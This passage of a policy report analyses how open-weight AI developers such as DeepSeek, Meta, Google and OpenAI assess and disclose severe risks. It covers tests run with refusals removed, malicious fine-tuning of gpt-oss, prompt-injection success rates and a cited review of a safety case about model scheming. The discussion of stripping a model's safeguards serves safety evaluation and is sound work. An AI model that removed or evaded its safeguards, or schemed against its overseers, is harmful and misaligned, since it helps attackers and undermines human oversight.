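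According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek does not go ahead with a release if the residual risk is unacceptable. It can instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capabilities.

The tests without guardrails are needed because the filters on DeepSeek's online service aren't included in the download. Accounts differ on which models must undergo these tests. 刘 writes that they apply in all four risk areas to every model DeepSeek plans to release as open weights, while IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and 程 list them as a condition for L2. The difference matters most for L1 models, which under the second account could be released after tests run with the service's filters in place.

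Even on the stricter reading, DeepSeek would be testing a model that still has its trained refusals, because switching off the service's filters does not remove them. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not describe any test on a deliberately misused or retrained version of the model. OpenAI ran such a test for gpt-oss, and Meta promises one for its open weights.

DeepSeek's mitigations start in training and continue after release. It checks the sources of its training data, filters the text, trains the model to behave safely and adds guardrails to its service. At L2 it prioritises measures that still work after release, which would favour data filtering over server-side measures. The licence and terms of use also cover the four kinds of harm. After release, DeepSeek follows news and research about the model and takes reports through a public contact channel.

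### How the policy compares with closed developers' frameworks

Unlike DeepSeek, Anthropic defined its thresholds as named levels of capability. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, two for automated AI research, and a checkpoint for autonomy. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. A fixed level avoids DeepSeek's problem with rank because it does not move when a competitor releases something, but someone has to decide where to set it. Anthropic had not explained how it set its own, said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. DeepSeek can use its ranking even when nobody knows where a fixed level should be. Outsiders could not have worked out either company's verdict from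 the published text.

For the other points, Meta's version 2 is a better comparison because it covers both Meta's closed Muse Spark and its open models, and Meta has published more about how it works. DeepSeek's written rules are stricter at the highest risk level, where DeepSeek withholds L3 weights by default. Meta dropped that rule for high-risk models in version 2. But DeepSeek's exception for a margin of safety could allow release much as the mitigations that Meta now accepts do, and DeepSeek alone decides whether the exception applies. Meta's rules also apply during development, while the conditions that DeepSeek has made public apply to release.

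At DeepSeek, an AI ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or above. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 adds that it brings in outside experts when necessary. Because it includes lawyers and security staff, the committee is a broader check than Meta's two executives, but it also includes the people who want to ship the product, and it is unclear whether a minority could block a release.

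Neither company gives an outsider a veto, but DeepSeek has started paying for outside assessment. Concordia AI published a systemic risk assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November 2026. 程 describes the assessment as independent work that DeepSeek commissioned. If 0813 stands for 13 August, it came more than three months after the version it covers, too late to influence any release of the weights that summer. DeepSeek now promises that every model card will confirm that the model went through the policy and summarise both the test results, including external ones, and the reasons for the release decision.

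Outside groups can run some checks without a developer's permission. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested another DeepSeek model in October 2026 without funding, free computing or special access from the company. Fangcun used the public API, so it could examine the model's behaviour but not the committee's reasoning.

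The wording and choice of risk areas suggest that DeepSeek's policy may have drawn more on the EU's rules than on Anthropic's framework. DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk", as the EU AI Act does, and its four risk areas are nearly the same as the four on the EU's list, without the radiological and nuclear part. Like the EU's list, the policy leaves out automated AI research, which Anthropic tracked. Chinese policy is another possible source, since the government's own AI safety framework covered open-source models in more depth in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

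The timing is only weak evidence that closed developers influenced DeepSeek's policy. 刘 discusses the policy alongside news from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. DeepSeek published its policy about two weeks after OpenAI's post. By then its committee was in place and a commissioned assessment had been published, so most of the work must have begun before that post.

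Whether DeepSeek will follow the policy is unknown, and 刘 doubts that any company will keep voluntary commitments once they conflict with its commercial interests. A staged release of the first L2 model, or a model card that includes a red-line analysis, would show that the policy has some effect on what DeepSeek ships.

### Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai

There is no sign of a comparable policy from the other four as of early December 2026, but the evidence is weaker for Tencent and Moonshot. For Alibaba and Z.ai, it includes the Future of Life Institute's finding, which is based on material up to 3 June 2026. That finding does not name Tencent or Moonshot. Both were missing from METR's list in December 2025, and either could have published a policy since then with less notice than DeepSeek would get.

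Z.ai is the hardest to classify. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI in 2026 calls for more cautious triggers for open-weight models. DeepSeek's three tiers are one way to set such triggers, because they tighten the conditions once a model reaches the top of the open-weight field, before it reaches the closed frontier. But it is unclear whether Z.ai has committed to following the framework for its own releases. If it has not, its Seoul promise remains unkept 22 months after the deadline.

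Concordia AI has been involved in all the main Chinese efforts. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework and the Z.ai document, and it assessed DeepSeek's model. If safety practices are spreading between Chinese developers, Concordia, a small outside organisation, may be doing more to spread them than any closed competitor.

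## What do open-weight developers report when they release a model?

A framework such as Meta's or DeepSeek's states what the company intends to do, and outsiders can check whether it did so mainly by reading the report it publishes with a model. Open-weight developers seem to have adopted the format of these reports more readily than the coverage of severe risks. Meta and Google both publish a model card with their open weights, but Meta's card for Muse Glimmer gives test results for only one of the company's three severe-risk areas, and the safety section of Google's technical report on Gemma 4 gives no results for severe risks.

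### What a closed model's report contains

Meta's reports on its closed Muse Spark models are a convenient standard for comparison because Meta also releases open-weight models and applies the same framework to both. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) begins with a summary of the model's risks, the governance of the release decision, the evaluation setup and the company's security practices. The preparedness assessment that follows treats chemical and biological capabilities separately from mitigations. Its cybersecurity part covers knowledge tests, attacks that the model carries out as an agent, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the original model, also assesses loss of control. Meta also included red-team results for Muse Spark 1.1.

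This structure lets a reader check the developer's reasoning. If the capability tests find a dangerous skill, the developer has to explain in the part on mitigations why release is still acceptable, and the part on governance should show who accepted that explanation.

Some of what closed developers report doesn't apply to open-weight models. For example, nobody can protect published weights from theft. More importantly, Meta cites Muse Spark Contemplating's refusals of hazardous chemistry and biology requests among its reasons for releasing the model within Meta AI. That is a fair argument for a model on Meta's own servers, but a report on an open-weight model would need evidence about what the model does once someone removes its refusals.

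Closed developers' reports also have gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning covertly work against the people in charge of them. The reviewers compared this argument with the company's framework and with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refers to the argument. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on the release or had meant it only as research. Closed developers' reports are therefore a good standard for how broad a report should be, but a weaker one for how it should explain the company's decision.

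### Ten open-weight releases

The table covers five Western and five Chinese models or model families. Nemotron is made by NVIDIA, Gemma by Google, GLM by Z.ai, Kimi by Moonshot, Qwen by Alibaba, and MiMo by the electronics company Xiaomi. Entries marked "Not found" are unresolved, and the developer may have reported the item.

| Model | Safety section | Dangerous capability results | Results without safeguards | Outside tester | Report before, with or after the weights |
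|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Separate safety paper | Yes | Yes, for deliberately misused versions | Not found | With |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | Chemical and biological only | Not stated in the card | None named in the card | Card with, technical report about 11 weeks after |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | Not found | Content safety only, with filters off | Not found | Card with, technical report about three months after |
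| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not found | Not found | Not found | Concordia AI, in a later commissioned assessment | Not found |
| Kimi K3 | Not found | Not found | Not found | UK and US government institutes, in their own assessment | Technical report after the hosted launch; order relative to the weights not found |
| Mistral Large 4, latest Nemotron, GLM-5.3, latest open Qwen, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

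Half the sample has no entries, so the table can't show whether Western developers report more than Chinese ones. The three models with the fullest entries also come from companies that run closed models, and those companies are the most likely to have safety reports.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's V3.2 report left out safety tests. These earlier releases only hint at what the developers report for newer models, since both could have changed their practice.

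### Ordinary safety results and evidence on severe risks

A release report can have a long safety section that doesn't cover severe risks. Ordinary safety benchmarks measure how often a model produces abuse, biased answers or sexual content, or refuses requests it should answer. These are mostly behaviours instilled by training. Tests for severe risks measure dangerous knowledge and skill, which remain when someone removes the model's refusals.

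On safety, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mainly covers whether the model produces prohibited content. Google lists five categories that its policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It claims major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category and "minimal policy violations" in tests of text and images, but gives no rates. "Dangerous content" includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so some test prompts may have concerned weapons. Even if they did, Gemma's refusals wouldn't show that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

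Google ran all these tests without safety filters, which is the right way to test a model that people will download without them. The model still had its safety training, so the tests did not cover a retrained version. The report also states that Google's testing upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, but it doesn't name a threshold from that framework or give a result against one. The model card may contain more on this.

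The lack of rates makes Google's claim of an improvement harder to interpret. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) put Gemma 2, 3 and 4 through the same automated attacks and found that Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, while Gemma 4 was the most resistant of the three. This supports Google's claim but suggests that Gemma 3, one of the models Google compared Gemma 4 with, was a weak baseline. Attacks that sought misinformation still often worked on Gemma 4. Readers of the technical report would have had little reason to expect this, because misinformation is not among Google's five policy categories.

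Meta's documents on Muse Glimmer contain more, including two benchmarks for risks to the model's users. On a privacy test called CIMemories, the model had a violation rate of 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 53.4% for a similar-sized Qwen model. On Siren AgentDojo, attacks on the model succeeded 28.4% of the time. Meta trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. These figures are useful to someone who wants to let the model manage an inbox, but they don't measure weapons risks.

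Meta's severe-risk evidence is in the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, which covers a version of the model that runs on consumer hardware. Meta confirms there that its framework did not cover Muse Glimmer, because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The company still assessed it "as a matter of prudence" and rated its cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower too.

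Only the chemical and biological rating is based on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. The model scored below Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 on all six benchmarks in the card, including VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, where it scored 37.0% and Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to enable new threats because more capable open-weight models already existed. DeepSeek's tiers are based on the same marginal-risk reasoning, which has the same weakness in both cases.

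Meta also ran its own tests of the specific obstacles that usually stop real attackers. These tests are probably a better measure of whether the model would help such an attacker, but in the card Meta reports only the verdict, again "moderate or lower", and no score. Meta also doesn't state whether it disabled the model's refusals for the biological tests. If it didn't, the model might have declined some questions that it could have answered.

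Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model with the same ratings. The inference has some support, because Meta distilled the smaller model from Muse Spark, and a student model seldom surpasses its teacher in every area. But Meta built Muse Glimmer specifically to carry out long tasks with software tools, which an automated cyberattack also involves, so a few direct tests would have been better evidence than a general ranking.

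Meta's longer technical report, which followed in October, is less informative on this point. In the section on trust, Meta lists chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control "assessments" together without giving results or mentioning that it inferred two of the ratings. Someone who read only that section would probably assume that Meta had tested for all of these risks.

### When the report appears

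Both Meta and Google published a short card with the weights and a longer report later. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, refers readers to a model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates 2 April 2026. The technical report followed in July. Developers of supporting software added Meta's Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and Meta's technical report on the model is dated 26 October. Meta also planned to publish a card first and a report later for Muse Spark Open.

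When a developer publishes a report after releasing a model's weights, criticism of the report can only affect the next model. The delay matters less for Muse Glimmer, because the model card released with its weights had more useful information about severe risks than the later report.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in a different order, offering it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July and details of the architecture, training and evaluations in a later technical report. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government testing bodies, gives 16 July as the launch date and describes the weights as still to come. The technology site TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights and the technical report. The public therefore had evidence about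 a severe risk before the weights were out, but it came from two governments. It is unclear whether Moonshot's report addresses their findings, or severe risks at all.

Some open-weight developers, like closed ones, document tests for severe risks. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from a project led by two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre. The paper's appendix on manual evaluations before release has sections on offensive cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as on disinformation and bad health advice. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, so it is not a frontier system. The developers cite Swiss and European ethical and regulatory standards as their guide, which makes Apertus weak evidence that closed developers influenced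 open ones.

### How far the reports can be compared

Even if every developer filled in every column of the table, the results would be hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how developers and academics measure AI capability and safety, published between 2018 and 2026 and selected from 2,207 unique records. It also audits public evidence on ten models, assessing capability, safety behaviour and disclosure separately. The audit is exploratory and not presented as a ranking, so the study is better evidence about the quality of safety reporting than about which developer is the most open.

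Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol for safety testing that developers applied consistently to the leading models. Organisations differ in the attacks they assume, the number of attempts they allow, and how they judge answers and report results. It is therefore almost impossible to compare one company's claim of "minimal policy violations" with another's attack success rate. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

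Two of the weaknesses they describe seem to affect the Muse Glimmer card. One is the lack of uncertainty estimates. They cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Meta's biology table also has no error margins, so a lead of 86.5% to 85.9% over Gemma 4 may be due to chance.

The other is saturation, which means that a test no longer separates strong models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The 86.5% is the 30-billion-parameter model's score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 89.1%, only 2.6 points higher. On VCT the gap was 11 points. A report that gave only the WMDP result would make the two models look almost equally knowledgeable.

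### What inspection of the weights can replace

Defenders of open weights can object that a lack of detail in the report matters less for an open model, because anyone can examine the model itself. Outsiders can test a closed model only through an interface that the company can change or cut off. With open weights, they can run as many tests as their budget allows, switch off the filters, retrain the model to see what it does without refusals, and study its internal activity. They can also repeat a test on the same version a year later.

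The study of three Gemma generations made a comparison that Google's report lacks. Meta's card gives biology results for Gemma 4, Qwen and Kimi K3 as well as for Muse Glimmer, which partly fills the gaps in other developers' reports. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on its developer's service, with the provider's filter active, and then tested the official weights on another company's servers without such a filter. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison for a closed model. However, Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning mode in the second setup, so the filter alone may not explain any differences.

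Open weights help defenders in another way. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. They disagree about whether to publish dangerous capabilities at all. Even if Delangue is right, a defender would still want to know what the developer found before release.

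Most outsiders begin inspecting a model only after its weights are public, which is too late to affect the decision to release them.

The weights also don't show how the developer made them. NVIDIA notes in its listing for Kimi K3 that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the training datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. Outsiders can test whether Kimi K3 can provide dangerous information, but without the training data they will find it much harder to learn whether Moonshot tried to filter that information out. Apertus's developers publish their training data, which makes such a check possible, but they say this openness is rare.

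Size limits inspection as well. The smaller version of Muse Glimmer takes up about 17 gigabytes, so a researcher with one good graphics card can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at four bits each need about 1.4 terabytes of memory just to load, or 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Retraining takes more memory. Anyone may inspect the model, but few can do so on their own machines, and fewer still have the specialists needed to judge an answer about pathogens.

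Most importantly, the weights do not show what the developer knew. If an outside team finds that a published model gives real help with a cyberattack, the developer may never have tested for it, may have tested badly, or may have found the problem and published anyway because a rival's model was worse. These cases call for very different responses, and outsiders can distinguish them only with the developer's own records.

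## How do open-weight developers test for dangerous capabilities?

Few open-weight developers have published tests of what their models can do with refusals removed, which is the version a malicious user would run. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' evaluations of 37 open-weight model families, released from the start of 2025 through April 2026, with four practices it proposes for open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. The fullest public accounts come from OpenAI, for gpt-oss, and from the Swiss project behind Apertus 1.5. Chinese developers have disclosed much less.

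### Why the shipped model is the wrong one to test

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals and run it without filters, so a dangerous capability test of an open-weight model has to measure the model's knowledge and abilities without these safeguards. A closed developer can reasonably count refusals and blocked requests as evidence of its model's safety, because its users can't remove the safeguards.

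Tse and colleagues argue that developers should go beyond this and estimate the most that a capable user could get out of the model with additional training. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources close to the original developer's. Although most people who download a model are ordinary users, what the better-resourced groups can do still matters, because a professional team can remove a model's refusals once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

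*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that retraining a model just to evaluate it is computationally expensive, which makes it especially hard to check the thousands of models already in circulation. Cost is less of an excuse for a large developer releasing one new model, since it has just paid for a far bigger training run.

### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how much safeguards limit a model's dangerous capabilities. It defines a model's effective dangerous capabilities as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in these capabilities between the model as shipped and the same model without its safeguards.

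The direct way to measure this would be to ask realistic questions about weapons and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They estimate the two halves separately instead:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Meta also used for Muse Glimmer. The toolkit reads off which of the four options the model considers most likely, so a refusal doesn't lower the score.
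- Compliance is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers wrote a new set for this with the help of a language model, including 283 questions about biological weapons.

Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = (accuracy × compliance without safeguards) − (accuracy × compliance with safeguards)

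In the Llama 3 results, accuracy on the biology questions was about 55% for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. If both models answered 5% of harmful questions as shipped and 95% without safeguards, multiplying accuracy by answer rate would give the small model about 0.03 as shipped and 0.52 without safeguards, and the large model about 0.04 and 0.81. Removing the safeguards would therefore add about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Someone who tested only the shipped versions would conclude that the two models were about equally harmless.

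Most of the original Llama 3 models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, while versions with their safeguards removed answered up to 95%. Llama 3.3 70B answered noticeably more than the other originals even as released. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had mostly suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The researchers found that the gap between original and altered models also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. One of their two methods of removing safeguards made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but the other left their quality nearly unchanged, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a worse model.

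The measure makes small models look too dangerous because a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If it also answers 95% of harmful questions, it scores 0.24. Correcting for guessing turns 55% accuracy into 40% real knowledge, and 85% into 80%. In the example above, the gap then doubles from 0.36 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest, instead of growing by about half. The correction therefore strengthens the finding that the gap grows with model size.

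Other limits are harder to fix. The WMDP questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on a real harmful request than on a multiple-choice question about the same subject, so Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure could overestimate the danger. They also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive retraining.

The researchers also reviewed developers' disclosures. As of July 2025, Meta had reported testing Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short safety evaluation covering crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested a version without safeguards.

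### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published such a test a month later, when it released gpt-oss. It retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, as an attacker might. It trained one version only to stop refusing requests, and trained others to also be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

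The imagined attacker has technical skill, good infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This last condition makes sense because anyone who could build one would have little use for gpt-oss. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third risk its Preparedness Framework tracks, because it judged that the model was far from the danger level and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

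Removing the refusals turned out to be easy. The retrained model refused almost nothing, and its general abilities stayed intact.

For biology, OpenAI also gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist material. It then ran four main tests and compared the model's results with those of its own closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

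| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
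| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in 52 unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Significantly better |

The Gryphon result is the clearest argument for this kind of test. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the expert baseline. It still scored below the experts at fixing faulty protocols, even after extra training aimed at that weakness, so its written knowledge was well ahead of its usefulness in the lab.

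*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge, whereas the study reports that the retrained version scored one point above it. The 1.2-point gap presumably describes gpt-oss before its biology training. In both comparisons, the two models scored almost the same on this test, and the best models were within five points of the expert estimate.

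OpenAI ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On average, the retrained versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

Retraining improved the model's cybersecurity performance very little. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The score on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. OpenAI also used five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together, and no model completed any of them without hints.

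The original model never refused in the cyber tests. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI estimated that with 367 tries per exercise, the model would solve 75% of the professional set at least once. That many tries may be practical when searching public code for flaws, but an attacker on a live network would risk being noticed.

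OpenAI then judged the model against the "High" level in its framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The study relied on a comparison with o3 rather than an experiment with novices. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, and because the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, it concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. That conclusion depends on o3's rating being correct. The margin may also have been small, because in July 2025 OpenAI had started treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

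The study presents its results as an input to the release decision and leaves the final rating to a broader process. It gives several reasons why the model's maximum capability could be higher than the tests showed. The study's training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown software flaws found in real products. Its tools were simple, and others have got better results from systems that divide the work among several agents. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker could try to put it back. Some test scores had margins of error of several points.

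These weaknesses are real, but the test was unusually demanding. A rival could use the same design to test its own model, and OpenAI said it hoped others would.

### Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues, who made Apertus 1.5, also argue that a developer has to judge an open model's usefulness for dangerous tasks separately from its refusals, because later training can remove the refusals. Before the release in October 2026, they made a version of each candidate model that didn't refuse requests, tested it themselves, and gave outside testers access to it.

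Each outside tester covered a different area. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, examined whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland looked at hacking, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. The project's safety lead then recommended for or against release. A single risk that was both severe and likely could block release.

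None did. In the weapons tests, the versions without refusals produced recipes that looked realistic but lacked the information needed to assemble anything at home and added nothing to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for attacks, and much less useful than other common open-weight models.

This test is narrower than OpenAI's. The weapons part assumes a moderately sophisticated person working at home, so it leaves out making biological and nuclear weapons. The project also removed the models' refusals without training them to be better at anything dangerous. The result is therefore better evidence of what an amateur could do with a modified download than of what an attacker with a million dollars could do. That seems a fair choice for a 70-billion-parameter model that trails the frontier. On WMDP, the larger Apertus scored 56.7% and Llama 3.3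 70B scored 57.1%, so an attacker gains little hazardous knowledge by switching from Llama to Apertus.

Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited ability, and that safety training helps less. That protection weakens as the models improve, and both sizes already scored about two points higher on WMDP than their 2025 predecessors. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because the project keeps its detailed criteria secret to avoid helping attackers, though it provides the review report on request.

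### What Chinese developers have said about their own tests

DeepSeek has said the most, though late. It released R1 in January 2025 without a safety evaluation and added a safety section when *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, eight months after the weights became available to download. In the paper, DeepSeek admits that open sharing "introduces potential risks of misuse" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study*, 2025). It also advises companies that build services on open models to add "comparable risk control measures", according to tech360.tv. A bank running R1 for its customers could follow this advice, but someone who wants R1's help with an attack won't.

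DeepSeek's tests seem to have focused more on ordinary safety than on severe risks. An unsigned online summary, *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, describes 1,120 in-house questions and gives writing out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" as an example of an unsafe answer. It also says that DeepSeek counted refusals triggered by its separate risk control system as safe answers. If the summary is accurate, the resulting score describes DeepSeek's online service, because the risk control system doesn't come with the weights. The paper it summarizes may also give results for the model alone.

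DeepSeek did not consistently report safety tests after the R1 section. Its V3.2 report three months later had none, and the company did not promise to test models without online filters until December 2026.

Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai. They report that the company cited dual-use risks in a statement of 14 August 2026. Their account does not name the partners or describe what they found. It is also unclear whether the partners tested a version without refusals, although the framework that Z.ai helped write calls worst-case testing under adversarial retraining necessary for open weights.

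Alibaba's latest known tests of its own models were on Qwen2.5, and they did not cover severe risks. Moonshot has no known dangerous capability results. Both companies may have run tests privately. Because so few of their results are known, some of the most detailed public evidence from 2025 on the biology capabilities of Chinese open-weight models came from OpenAI, a competitor that needed those models as a baseline.

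### The marginal risk argument

OpenAI needed that baseline because much of its case rests on marginal risk. Write *E* for the models and tools that already exist, and *R* for the expected harm from everything available to attackers. The marginal risk of a new release is then

marginal risk = *R*(*E* + new model) − *R*(*E*)

The difference is zero for a copy of a model that attackers can already download, but the argument is harder to apply to a model that is slightly better than that one.

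Nobody can measure *R* directly, so developers compare test scores. OpenAI found that another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without advancing the frontier much. It did not retrain the Chinese models it used for comparison, which probably made them look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. This makes the estimate of marginal risk cautious, because it exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, but it also understates the danger that existing models already posed.

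The choice of *E* also matters. Tse and colleagues would compare an open release with both proprietary models and existing tools. An open-weight model that only matches a closed model can still add risk if the closed model's developer monitors use and bans accounts, because those controls make the closed model less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's comparison with open-weight models is therefore more relevant here than its comparison with o3, which is mainly useful for placing gpt-oss below the High level.

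A more serious objection is the one that also applies to DeepSeek's tiers, that many small steps add up. Suppose that a score of 70 on some test would mean real help for a novice, and that the best open-weight model scores 50. Developers agree that a release is acceptable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best model already available. Seven releases later the best model scores 71, and every developer followed the rule. The marginal risks add up exactly:

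sum of marginal risks = *R*(after the last release) − *R*(before the first)

A developer might reply that a competitor would have released a similar model anyway. This is a decent excuse for the second developer to reach a given level of capability, but not for the first, whose release adds that capability to everyone else's baseline.

Harm probably doesn't rise evenly with test scores. A novice who still lacks one essential piece of knowledge may fail completely, so a model that supplies it could enable far more damage than its extra 3 points suggest. In principle, the rule should stop that model because its marginal risk would be large. But some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error as wide as those 3 points, so even a careful developer might not notice anything unusual.

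The objection is therefore a good reason not to use marginal risk as the only test for a release. It doesn't show that releasing gpt-oss was a mistake, because OpenAI also argued that the model was below a fixed danger level. OpenAI itself recommends assessing absolute as well as marginal risk, to avoid a series of releases that gradually reaches the High level without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether accumulated progress calls for a different threshold. The simplest way to do this would be to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on a particular date, as well as with the latest competitor. In the example, the third release would already be 9 points above the baseline, so developers would have to discuss the increase before scores reached 70.

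### When to test again

A test result describes one model at one time, and developers often want to reuse it for the next version. Tse and colleagues propose that a developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change in:

- the training data or the methods used after the main training run
- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the way the developer releases it

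Meta inferred two of Muse Glimmer's ratings from the closed Muse Spark, and those two would probably not meet this standard. At least two of the four triggers apply, because Meta built Muse Glimmer to work with software tools and released its weights.

All of these are changes that the developer makes, but a published model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Other people could later overcome several of the limits in OpenAI's study, for example with better agent software or larger sets of specialist training data. Cheaper computing would have a similar effect, since an attack that needs 367 tries becomes more attractive when each try costs less. A worst-case estimate from August 2025 may therefore be too low for the same gpt-oss weights today. A marked improvement in the tools people use with open-weight models would be a sensible additional trigger.

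If a new test shows that a published model is unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues expect the response to come from the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host model files. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even Hugging Face, one such platform, can struggle to find and remove models that break its rules. A new result would still show defenders what attackers can now do, and it would correct the baseline before the next developer uses it to argue that its own model adds almost no risk.

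## What have outside testers found in released open-weight models?

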